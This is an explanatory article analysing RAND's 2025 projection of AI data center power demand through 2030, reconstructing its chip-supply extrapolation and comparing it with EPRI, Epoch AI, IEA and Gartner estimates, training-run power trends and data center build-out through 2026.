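# RAND's "AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth" and electric power as a limit on AI scaling

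## What the report projects, and how it extrapolates from chip supply

RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, published *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* in January 2025. In it, Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Lennart Heim estimate how much electric power the world's AI data centers would need by 2030 if the supply of AI chips kept growing exponentially, and consider what that would mean for the position of the United States. AI chips are processors specialized for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. A data center is a building or campus that houses thousands of these chips and supplies them with power and cooling.

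AI data centers worldwide could need 10 gigawatts (GW) of additional power capacity in 2025 alone, 68 GW in total by 2027, and 327 GW by 2030, according to the newsletter in which RAND announced the findings, *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need* (2025). ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), a survey by the United Nations telecommunications agency that draws on the RAND study, gives a worldwide total of about 21 GW for 2025. The 2030 projection is nearly four times the 88 GW capacity of all the world's data centers in 2022, a figure from RAND's key findings as reproduced in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*.

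RAND separately forecast that the largest single training run could need up to 8 GW by 2030, based on a different trend. It also warned that American companies short of power at home might build abroad. The rest of the argument depends on the worldwide totals.

### Capacity, consumption and overhead

Power capacity is the most electricity a facility can draw at one moment, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 MW, about the output of one nuclear reactor). Energy consumption is the electricity it uses over a period, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A facility that drew 1 GW continuously for a year would use 8.76 TWh.

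Data centers usually draw less power than their capacity. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, an August 2024 study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, cites average draws of 40 to 60% of capacity for American data centers of all kinds. AI data centers use a larger share. At 70%, a rate also used below to check RAND's starting point, 327 GW of capacity would draw about 229 GW on average, or some 2,000 TWh a year. American power plants produced an average of 477 GW in 2023, by Epoch AI's figure, so RAND's total for 2030 would use the equivalent of almost half of American generation.

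Converting a number of chips into gigawatts also requires an overhead multiplier, the ratio of the whole facility's power to the rated power of its chips. In *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) of SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the semiconductor industry, calculate the power needed for Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time. The chip is rated at 700 watts. Adding its share of the server's other parts (ordinary processors, memory, network links) brings the total to 1,275 watts, and adding its share of the cluster's storage and switches brings it to 1,389. This total, which the industry calls critical IT power, excludes cooling and losses in power delivery. These add perhaps another quarter in a modern AI data center, bringing the total to just over 1,700 watts. Epoch AI also uses 1,700. The overhead multiplier for an H100 is therefore about 2.4, and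 a hundred thousand H100s need roughly 170 MW.

Installed capacity is the power needed by all AI chips in place at a given date, as distinct from the capacity added in a year. Much of the disagreement about RAND's number is about which of these two grows by 70%.

### The starting point

The projection starts from 10.7 GW of AI capacity worldwide at the beginning of 2025. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, reports this figure and checks it in two ways.

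One check starts from electricity use. Data centers worldwide consumed about 415 TWh in 2024, an average of 47 GW. AI servers accounted for some 15% of that, or 7 GW, which implies a capacity of about 10 GW if they ran at 70% of it. The other check starts from the number of chips. In mid-2024 the Nvidia and Google chips in existence had the computing power of about 4 million H100s. At 1,500 watts each, which assumes slightly less overhead than the figure above, they needed 6 GW. Installed computing power had been doubling every ten months or so, which would bring the total to around 9 GW by 2025. Both checks are rough, and the second ignores that newer chips do more work per watt. Still, it would be hard to reconcile these numbers with a base as low as 5 GW or as high as 20 GW.

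For the years before its base, RAND gives 0.4 GW in 2020 and 4.3 GW in 2023, crediting both figures to Patel and colleagues. ITU presents them as figures for the United States, probably by mistake. Patel and colleagues counted worldwide chip shipments, and Epoch AI quotes SemiAnalysis as finding only 3 GW of AI capacity in all of North America at the end of 2023, less than the supposed U.S. total. If 4.3 GW is the world total, North America held about 70% of it, which is plausible. ITU itself compares the 4.3 GW with RAND's 21 GW for 2025, and CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, lists RAND's series under global AI data centers, with a base of 11 GW in 2024.

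The report bases its projection on chip production, which gives a slower and more defensible growth rate than the historical trend. From 2020 to 2023, capacity grew by a factor of 2.2 each year. Six more years at that pace, starting from 10.7 GW, would bring it to more than 1,200 GW at the end of 2030, about as much as all the power plants in the United States can generate together.

### Where the 70% comes from

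According to EPRI, RAND took its growth rate from the Epoch AI study, which estimated that production of AI chips could grow 30 to 100% a year through 2030. EPRI's notes describe 70% as the middle case.

The range rests on two manufacturing bottlenecks. The first was advanced packaging, the step in which TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, joins each processor to stacks of very fast memory. TSMC could package 14,000 to 15,000 wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) a month in December 2023. It expected to reach 33,000 to 35,000 by the end of 2024 and planned to expand capacity by 60% a year through 2026. The second was the memory, for which SK Hynix, the leading supplier, projected 60% annual growth in demand, while one analyst firm expected production volume to rise 45% a year. Silicon wafers were not scarce, since the 2 million H100s expected for 2024 would take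 up only about 5% of TSMC's capacity on the relevant production line.

Epoch AI also looked at the companies' sales forecasts. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50% a year, or about 35% in number of chips after removing price increases. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, expected 70% growth in revenue, or about 60% in chips. Growth of 70% a year in chips is therefore above both companies' forecasts and the announced packaging plans, though below the growth in packaging in its best year. EPRI's own table lists it as "aggressive" scale-up, which seems fair for a rate that has to hold for six years. CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* notes that reaching 100%, the top of the range, assumes frictionless scaling at every stage of the supply chain.

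### Reconstructing the projection

The table below reconstructs the totals from these inputs and may differ in detail from RAND's own calculation. It starts from 10.7 GW, adds 10 GW in 2025, and increases the annual addition by 70% each year after that. The last column instead uses EPRI's method, which applies 70% annual growth to the installed total, from a base of 10 GW.

| End of year | Added in the year (GW) | Installed total, reconstructed (GW) | RAND's figure (GW) | Total growing 70% a year from 10 GW |
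|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| 2026 | 17 | 38 | | 29 |
| 2027 | 29 | 67 | 68 | 49 |
| 2028 | 49 | 116 | | 84 |
| 2029 | 84 | 199 | | 142 |
| 2030 | 142 | 341 | 327 | 241 |

The reconstruction is within 2% of RAND's figure for 2027 and within 5% for 2030. No single growth rate reproduces both figures exactly (the first requires 73% and the second 68%), so RAND presumably rounded something or included a detail that the reconstruction omits. That detail could be the retirement of old chips, but the effect would be small. Scrapping every chip installed before 2025 by the end of 2030 would lower the total only from 341 to 331 GW, because additions grow so fast that almost all the capacity is new, with 142 GW added in the final year alone.

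A March 2024 forecast by Patel and colleagues supports the early part of the curve, but it is not independent evidence because RAND relied on the same analysts for its historical data. They expected AI demand to pass 10 GW by early 2025 and reach about 40 GW by 2026, compared with 38 GW in the table. Their figures exclude cooling, so they imply slightly higher demand than RAND's.

EPRI takes the same 70% and reports 140 GW worldwide for 2030, less than half of RAND's total. Two things explain the gap.

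The larger cause is that the two projections end a year apart. EPRI's figure is 10 GW multiplied by 1.7 five times, which covers the start of 2025 to the end of 2029, while RAND's 327 GW fits the end of 2030. At the end of 2029, the reconstruction gives 199 GW and EPRI's calculation gives 142 GW, a difference of 57 GW due to method. Growth during 2030 then adds another 142 GW to the reconstruction. The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps. If EPRI's calculation were extended to the end of 2030, it would reach 241 GW, and method and the extra year would each account for about 100 GW of the gap. Either way, about half or more of the gap comes from the different end dates used for "2030".

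The rest depends only on the capacity added in 2025. If the installed total grows by 70% a year, the yearly additions also grow by 70%, so the two ways of compounding differ only in their starting point. Growing EPRI's 10 GW total by 70% would add 7 GW in 2025, whereas RAND adds 10 GW. The extra 3 GW then grows at the same rate. RAND's total therefore nearly doubles in the first year, rises 82% in the second, and approaches 70% annual growth only at the end of the decade.

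EPRI's figures partly support RAND's starting point. Bloomberg expected the largest cloud companies to invest $371 billion in AI data centers in 2025, which EPRI calculates could buy about 10 GW. Roughly half the money would go to chips, enough for some 5 million of Nvidia's B200s at close to 2,000 watts each. But EPRI adds that capacity probably would not double within a year, because data centers come online some time after the spending. RAND's curve follows the supply of chips, and a count of chips actually switched on would lag behind it. When additions grow by 70% a year, a twelve-month delay lowers the total for the end of 2030 by 142 GW.

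### Other rates, other totals

EPRI sets the chip-supply estimate beside three others, all from the same base of 10 GW.

| What the estimate extrapolates | Growth per year | Worldwide AI capacity in 2030, per EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of installed Nvidia chips, adjusted for efficiency | 64% | 120 GW |
| AI chip production, the rate RAND used | 70% | 140 GW |
| Cloud companies' investment, at the 2025 growth rate | 40% | 100 GW |
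| Cloud companies' investment, as forecast by Bloomberg Intelligence | 5% | 60 GW |

The first row starts from the computing power of installed Nvidia chips, which was growing 2.3-fold a year. Chips were becoming about 1.4 times as efficient each year, so the power they needed grew 1.64-fold a year (2.3 divided by 1.4). This row comes closest to extrapolating an observed trend, and its result is close to that of the chip-production row.

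The two investment rows assume that a dollar buys the same amount of power capacity every year, on the grounds that chip performance per dollar and per watt improve at about the same rate. In the lowest case, investment rises only from $371 billion in 2025 to $525 billion in 2032, which pays for 10 GW a year at first and about 13 GW a year by 2030. Even with such slow growth, AI capacity would be six times its starting level by the end of the decade.

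The 100 GW in the 40% row doesn't match EPRI's description of how it was calculated. According to EPRI's note, the figure starts from 10 GW, adds 14 GW in 2025 and continues "through the end of 2029". If each addition is 40% larger than the last, the total is 110 GW at the end of 2028 and 163 GW at the end of 2029. That is more than the 142 GW that comes from 70% growth in the total, because a large first addition can outweigh a much higher growth rate over five years. A table of percentages doesn't show this. The corrected figure also weakens EPRI's remark that its approaches give broadly similar results, which was already a little generous for a range from 60 to 140 GW.

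The projection depends more on the assumed growth rate of chip production in later years. Across Epoch AI's full range of growth rates, with everything else unchanged, the reconstruction gives 138 GW at the end of 2030 for growth of 30% a year and 641 GW for 100%. It gives 155 GW at the 35% growth implied by TSMC's forecast and 274 GW at AMD's 60%. RAND's 327 GW falls within this more than fourfold range, which reflects only uncertainty about chip production.

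London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) also extrapolates from chip supply, but it uses an even lower growth rate and projects just 63 GW of new capacity worldwide from 2025 through 2030, compared with 331 GW in the reconstruction. The consultancy wrote it for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group worried that households would pay for power plants that data centers never use. It started with the 3.85 million data center chips shipped in 2023 and assumed that production would grow by 10.7% a year and that each new chip would need about 1,500 watts in 2025 and 1,750 by 2030. Forecasts by American grid operators and utilities added up to 57 GW of data center growth over the same six years. Meeting them would take more than 90% of the world's new chips, and since the United States bought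 slightly less than half, the consultancy concluded that the forecasts were too high.

Nearly all of the difference between London Economics International's estimate and RAND's comes from the 10.7% growth rate. Using that rate in the reconstruction cuts the capacity added by 2030 from 331 GW to 79 GW. The rate is a poor choice because it was derived from the whole semiconductor industry, which had grown by 6.1% a year over the previous decade and which most forecasters expected to grow by between 6% and 11%. AI chips are a small part of that industry, and their production can grow by taking wafers from other products. Nvidia's shipments of data center GPUs rose 42%, from 2.64 million in 2022 to 3.76 million in 2023. At RAND's rate, the 57 GW would need about a sixth of the new supply, so there would be no reason in chip supply to doubt the utilities. Chip supply doesn't prove that they overestimated,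 though they may have, since developers often file requests for one project in several places.

### What chip supply leaves out

RAND projects how much power AI would need if chip supply kept growing exponentially. Chip makers expand only if they expect to sell, so six years of 70% growth requires, besides enough factories, buyers for every chip, money to pay for them, and powered buildings to put them in. The method does not include any of these last three as a variable.

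At EPRI's rate of about $37 billion per gigawatt, the 142 GW added in 2030 would cost about $5.3 trillion, fourteen times the 2025 figure. Epoch AI had assumed that a dollar spent on chips would buy twice as much power capacity by 2030, which could reduce the total to about $2.6 trillion. Either sum would require AI to earn revenue on a scale that can't be inferred from chip-packaging capacity. EPRI says all its extrapolations are "not robust evidence about future growth" toward the end of the decade, because they depend on investment continuing to climb.

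Technical change could raise or lower the total. The 70% refers to the number of chips of a fixed size, but London Economics International calculates that chips have been drawing about 3% more power per square millimeter each year. Including that increase would raise the reconstructed total for 2030 from 341 to about 380 GW. Better efficiency does not lower the projection. A chip that does twice the work for the same electricity counts the same, because the method assumes users will find work for the extra capacity.

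The most important omission is power supply, because the projection was used to make an argument about power. A forecast based on chip supply estimates how much electricity the chips would need without testing whether that much will be available. If it isn't, companies will order fewer chips and the forecast will be wrong. In the subtitle of their 2024 piece, Patel and colleagues had already described AI's gigawatt ambitions as limited by data centers, not chips. Epoch AI, whose study supplied the 70% figure, also concluded that power would probably become a constraint before chip manufacturing did. Using the growth that utilities and analysts expected, it estimated that the United States would have room for about 30 GW of AI capacity by 2030, up from 3 GW at the end of 2023. It called its assumptions conservative. Still, if half of RAND's 327 GW were in the United States, the share that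 EPRI assumes, the country would need about 164 GW for AI, more than five times Epoch AI's estimate.

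## How much power one training run needs

A training run is the continuous computation that produces one AI model, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. According to RAND's findings, as reproduced by TweakTown, if training compute keeps growing as it has, one of the largest runs might need as much as 1 GW in 2028 and 8 GW in 2030, all at a single site. Eight gigawatts is about 2% of the 327 GW that RAND projects for all AI data centers.

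xAI trained its Grok 3 model in Memphis, in a data center called Colossus with a peak capacity of about 150 MW. That was already 5% of the local utility's peak demand, EPRI reports. An 8 GW site would need nearly three times as much power as the whole utility supplies at its peak.

### Why one large load is harder to supply

Ten 800 MW sites use as much electricity as one 8 GW site but are much easier to supply, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025). Smaller sites can go next to existing power plants that stand idle most of the year, and the most spare capacity Epoch AI found at any one gas plant was about 800 MW. An 8 GW site would also need more power than any single long-distance transmission corridor in the United States can carry, since the largest carry only 6 to 7 GW.

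Utilities also take a financial risk when they build lines and plants for one very large customer, because if that customer goes bankrupt or needs less power than expected, they have to find another buyer for several gigawatts in the same place. The power draw of a large cluster can swing by hundreds of megawatts, which the surrounding grid has to absorb. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said that some sites could readily take 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work". Larger loads also wait longer for a grid connection.

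### From training compute to power

The amount of computation in a run depends on how much power the chips get, how much computation they do per unit of energy, and how long they run. Power therefore grows more slowly than compute:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run duration)

In Epoch AI's forecast for EPRI, training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the rate for leading models since 2018. Efficiency improves by 33 to 52% a year. The lower figure averages the trends for AI chips in general (26%) and the most widely used ones (40%). The higher figure adds a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which could double the computation per watt over five years. Run duration grows by 10 to 20% a year. With the middle values for efficiency and duration, power grows about 2.6-fold a year (4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15)).

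EPRI's full range for annual growth, which also allows for uncertainty about compute growth, is 2.2 to 2.9 times. From this, EPRI forecasts that the largest run will need 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. The 2030 figures match five years of growth from 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. The table applies the same method to several sets of inputs, including two with newer estimates.

| Inputs | Compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Duration, per year | Power, per year | Largest run at the start of 2030 |
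|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical rates | 4.0× | 1.40× | 1.26× | 2.3× | 5 GW |
| EPRI, fast efficiency and duration growth | 4.2× | 1.52× | 1.20× | 2.3× | 5 GW |
| EPRI, middle values | 4.2× | 1.42× | 1.15× | 2.6× | 9 GW |
| EPRI, slow efficiency and duration growth | 4.2× | 1.33× | 1.10× | 2.9× | 16 GW |
| Newer compute estimate | 5.0× | 1.42× | 1.15× | 3.1× | 22 GW |
| Newer compute and duration estimates | 5.0× | 1.42× | 1.40× | 2.5× | 8 GW |

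The formula's result in the first row is close to the actual growth in the power of the largest runs, which was about 2.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2025. EPRI expects faster growth from now on, mainly because it expects runs to lengthen more slowly. Many frontier runs already last around 100 days. A run longer than 14 or 15 months would produce a worse result than one that started later, with better chips and algorithms, and finished at the same time. If developers can't lengthen a run, they need a bigger cluster to do the same computation.

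Developers could also settle for less computation, and this possibility is the forecast's weakest point. Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary that limits on how long training runs can last might slow compute growth rather than speed up power growth. It therefore also extrapolates the historical 2.2-fold trend, which gives the low end of its range, 4 GW.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models is growing 5-fold a year. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a range of 4- to 6-fold a year since 2020 and lists Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known run, so the 5-fold estimate may be based on little evidence from 2026. Training runs have also lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, faster than EPRI assumed. Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. After that, power would have to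 grow about 3.5-fold a year to sustain 5-fold growth in compute, so the last row of the table probably can't hold until 2030.

RAND's 8 GW is well within the range of these results. If growth is measured from Colossus's 150 MW instead of EPRI's 80 MW trend value, power would have to grow only 2.2-fold a year for five years to reach 8 GW. RAND's two figures are harder to reconcile, since going from 1 GW in 2028 to 8 GW in 2030 means growth of 2.8 times a year. At that rate, the largest run at the start of 2025 would have needed about 44 MW, less than a third of what Colossus could draw, so the 1 GW figure was probably too low.

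### The trend in supercomputers

A more direct method is to project from the machines themselves instead of from training compute. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they opened. Computing performance grew 2.5-fold a year, in equal parts from more chips and better chips, while the power required roughly doubled each year. If these trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will need 9 GW of power, two million chips and $200 billion of hardware. Pilz and colleagues thought industry could probably provide the chips and the money, and that power would be the main constraint.

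The result is close to RAND's 8 GW, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because Pilz and Heim worked on both studies. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. Coverage is especially poor for Google, which says little about its own chips.

The choice of starting year matters too. The largest AI supercomputer in January 2019 was Summit, a scientific machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that needed 13 MW, according to Epoch AI. Colossus required 300 MW in March 2025, so the power needed by the largest machine grew only about 1.7-fold a year over that period. At that pace it would reach a little over 4 GW by mid-2030. Summit was unusually large for its time, and companies weren't yet building such machines for language models, so the faster trend is probably the better guide. Still,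 the forecast shouldn't be taken as precise, because changing the starting point cuts it by half.

### What a power ceiling would do

If the power available to the largest run stopped growing, training compute could still grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year (4.2 ÷ 2.6) through better chips and longer runs. Over five years, this would multiply compute by 11 instead of 1,300. Within EPRI's ranges for efficiency and duration, the multiple would be from 7 to 20. Reaching the 1,300-fold increase would take about 15 years at this rate, and longer once runs hit their maximum length.

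A complete freeze in power is an extreme case. If power for the largest run could grow by 50% a year, compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year, or about 80-fold over five years. If power grew on trend until it hit a ceiling of 2 GW, compute would then keep growing, but much more slowly, and the largest run at the start of 2030 would have between a fifth and a quarter of the compute that the middle forecast implies.

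Better algorithms also improve models. EPRI cites an estimate that they have cut the computation needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. Combined with 1.6-fold annual growth in compute, this would still increase effective compute almost 5-fold a year, compared with almost 13-fold without the ceiling. This assumes algorithms would keep improving at the same rate, which is doubtful if researchers need ever more computation for their experiments.

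Developers could also use a larger share of their chips for training. According to one report that EPRI cites, OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training models in 2024, $2 billion on running them for users and $1 billion on research computing. The leading companies could also take a larger share of the world's AI compute, since Epoch AI finds that they do not use most of it. But a company that goes from training on half of its chips to training on all of them doubles its training compute only once, and a few months of growth at the old rate would use up that gain.

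### Training across several sites

A limit on one site's power doesn't have to limit a training run, because developers can divide the run between sites. Under the simplest method, data parallelism, every site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of each batch of training data. Each site then calculates a gradient, the set of small changes to the model's parameters that would improve its performance on that data. The sites exchange and combine their gradients, then update their copies of the model before starting the next batch. They repeat this exchange hundreds of thousands of times or more, each time sending one number for every parameter in the model, though they don't need to send the training data.

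Epoch AI analyzed a hypothetical 10 GW training run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and the sites finish a batch about every five seconds. They then have to exchange data in less than a quarter of a second, or the exchanges would add more than five days to a 100-day run.

Distance is a minor problem, since a signal takes only 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 km of fiber that connect the sites. Moving the gradients takes about 190 milliseconds more if each link carries 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that this network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. That estimate may be low. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel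 of SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion, although those deals may cover far more than one training network. Even $10 billion would be small compared with the roughly $240 billion that the buildings and chips would cost.

Companies already split training runs across data centers on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 1.5 across data centers in several metropolitan areas, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as models trained on multiple clusters. Nvidia has tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model using two data centers 1,000 km apart. Newer training methods, in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones, are even easier to divide because the attempts don't depend on one another. But more links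 mean more points of failure, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get the power.

Dividing a run across sites removes the limit set by one site's grid connection and nearby transmission lines, but the run still needs 10 GW, about 3.7 million GPUs and the money to buy them. Epoch AI concludes that power is unlikely to slow AI scaling significantly. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by an international group of experts, likewise judges that energy will probably not stop scaling before 2030. This seems right for a single run but is less clear if several companies train at once. Three 10 GW runs would use all of the 30 GW that Epoch AI conservatively estimated for AI in the whole United States by 2030, leaving no power to run models for users.

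### The largest sites in late 2026

A single site reached 1 GW earlier than RAND projected. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest AI data center in November 2026 was Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 in Tennessee followed with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. These figures exclude cooling. With Epoch AI's default allowances for the rest of the facility, New Carlisle would need about 1.2 GW in total and Colossus 2 about 1.3 GW. The estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

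This doesn't show that anyone has trained a model with 1 GW, because a company can divide a site among many jobs. Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2: its owner SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor. EPRI notes that companies may deliberately build more capacity than one run requires, since they can use the remaining chips to serve customers. A training run may therefore use much less power than its site can supply.

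But the capacity for larger training runs has kept up with the trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Dividing the second growth rate by the first gives an efficiency gain of about 43% a year, well within the range that EPRI assumed.

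Current plans fall behind that pace. The largest site on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2.26 GW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, while the recent trend would put the largest site at about 3.7 GW by then. With cooling, Fairwater would need perhaps 2.7 GW, a third of RAND's figure for 2030. But Epoch AI counts only projects under construction, and the largest data centers now go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a company that wanted 8 GW in one place by the end of 2030 might not have started building yet. The developer Crusoe says it has designed a 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming to expand to 10 GW.

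## What has been built since, and what other forecasts say

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW to run. RAND had projected 21 GW for that date. The two figures measure nearly the same thing, but the gap does not simply mean that RAND's projection was too low.

### From chips sold to chips running

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei sell each quarter, mostly from financial reports. It multiplies the number of each type by its rated power, which is the most power the chip can draw continuously, and then by 2.5 to account for overhead. The count leaves out smaller makers such as Cerebras, and part of the data for the last quarter of 2025 is extrapolated. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the underlying estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way.

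The multiplier of 2.5 comes from a data center full of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 servers and may be too high for the average site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses lower multipliers, from 2.1 to 2.4, to estimate the power of individual sites. It multiplies 1.74 for servers and networking by 1.2 for the rest of the facility at the largest cloud companies, or by 1.4 elsewhere. EPRI's figure of 1,500 watts per H100 also implies a multiplier of 2.1. With 2.1 instead of 2.5, the 30 GW becomes 25 GW.

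Some of the chips were also not running yet. The cloud company CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that installation took about three months, though by late that year it took only weeks. Nvidia may also book a sale before the hardware arrives. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the computing power sold by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 20 million H100s. Of these, 16 million would be running if the delay between sale and operation were one quarter, and 12 million if it were two.

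Power drops less because the newest chips do the most computation per watt. The table adds up the rated power in Epoch AI's quarterly sales data and applies both multipliers.

| Chips running at the end of 2025 | Rated power of the chips (GW) | Facility power, overhead 2.1 (GW) | Facility power, overhead 2.5 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sold through December | 12 | 25 | 30 |
| All sold through September | 10.9 | 23 | 27 |
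| All sold through June | 8.8 | 18 | 22 |

RAND's 21 GW is toward the low end of this range. Its estimate that AI data centers would add 10 GW in 2025 was too low, since the same sales data give 12 to 17 GW, depending on the delay and multiplier used. The total is still close because RAND also started from a fairly high base.

The lower part of that 12 to 17 GW range looks more likely. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, which would put 9 to 12 GW of the 2025 growth there. But American data centers of all kinds added only 8.5 GW that year, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). Some of the new chips will have replaced older servers in existing buildings, and others probably had no data center to go into yet.

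### Where the total stood in 2026

Epoch AI finds that the installed base of computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Sales had reached 12.6 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, so this growth added about 20 million more. If the added chips were as efficient as those sold in the summer of 2025, all chips sold by mid-2026 would need 41 to 49 GW. The reconstruction of RAND's method gives 38 GW for the end of 2026, so sales were at least six months ahead of that projection.

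Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the power capacity of AI chips already in place. The 99 AI data centers it tracks have a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling. Colossus 2, with 1,246 MW of IT power, has overtaken New Carlisle as the largest. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing power. Dividing 20.4 GW by 0.46 gives about 44 GW worldwide.

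The 44 GW estimate is very rough. The 90% interval for the coverage is 30 to 79%, which corresponds to a total of 26 to 68 GW. The coverage is also a share of computing power, not electricity. The sites on the list mostly opened in 2024 or later, so the chips elsewhere are probably older and need more electricity for the same work, and the true total may be somewhat above 44 GW. The estimate isn't fully independent of the sales data either, because Epoch AI used them to estimate the coverage. Still, it gives no sign that the world has fallen behind RAND's curve.

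### The growth still needed

If the installed total was 30 GW at the end of 2025, it has to grow about 1.5-fold a year to reach RAND's 68 GW by the end of 2027, and 1.6-fold a year to reach 327 GW by the end of 2030. If it was 25 GW, both rates are close to 1.7-fold.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This figure is not directly comparable to the 1.6, because it tracks computing power rather than electricity, and what the industry adds each quarter rather than the total in place.

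The easier correction is for efficiency. Leading chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). So while the computing power of each quarter's new chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the electric power they need grows about 1.8-fold (2.5 ÷ 1.4). Sales data show a similar gain in efficiency. Between the first three quarters of 2024 and the same months of 2025, the computing power sold rose 2.8-fold, while the chips' rated power doubled from 2.7 to 5.5 GW.

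That 1.8 is comparable with the 1.7 that RAND assumed for yearly additions. But the additions no longer have to grow that fast, because those in 2025 were larger than RAND expected. The chips sold that year needed about 16.5 GW by Epoch AI's count, or 14 GW with the lower multiplier.

| Yearly growth in additions needed to reach | With overhead of 2.5 | With overhead of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 68 GW at the end of 2027 | 10% | 33% |
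| 327 GW at the end of 2030 | 46% | 54% |

The 2027 figure therefore looks well within reach, at least as far as chips are concerned. If additions kept growing 1.8-fold a year, the total for 2030 would be close to 700 GW, more than twice RAND's, though few people expect that. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is already slowing, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull before the sales figures include Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. If growth in computing power fell from 2.5-fold to twofold a year, additions measured in power would grow 43% a year and the total would reach about 300 GW, slightly below RAND's projection.

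Money is the harder limit. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of facility capacity costs about $30 billion, so the 110 GW that the 46% path adds in 2030 would cost $3.3 trillion. Investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 and would have to grow about 35% a year to reach that level by 2030. That is half the recent rate of 70% at the largest cloud companies, but it would have to continue for four more years, and their investment already takes up most of their operating profits.

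### Forecasts of electricity use

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, projects far lower demand than RAND. It expects all the world's data centers together to use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026). RAND's 327 GW, at 70% average use, would consume about 2,000 TWh a year for AI alone.

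The IEA's method is closer to RAND's than this gap suggests. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* describes the agency's 2025 model as a worldwide extension of a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory model, which starts from equipment shipments and multiplies them by assumptions about how hard the equipment runs and how much cooling it needs. The difference is in the growth rate. Consumption at AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030, or grow about 25% a year. Five more years of 50% growth would multiply consumption by 7.6.

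That slowdown would have to begin almost immediately, and there is little sign of it. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the IEA still expected demand to double by 2030 as of November 2026, supported by $4 trillion of spending. At $30 billion per gigawatt, $4 trillion would buy at most about 130 GW of new AI capacity. Reaching RAND's total would require adding roughly 300 GW to the capacity that existed at the end of 2025.

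Gartner, a market research firm, forecasts higher demand. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026) reports that Gartner expects all data centers to use 565 TWh in 2026 and over 1,200 TWh in 2030. Gartner puts AI servers at 95 TWh in 2025, 175 TWh in 2026 and 258 TWh in 2027, and at nearly half of the total by 2030. Half of 1,200 TWh over a year is an average draw of 68 GW. At 70% use, and with cooling added, that implies AI capacity of about 120 to 140 GW, or around 40% of RAND's figure.

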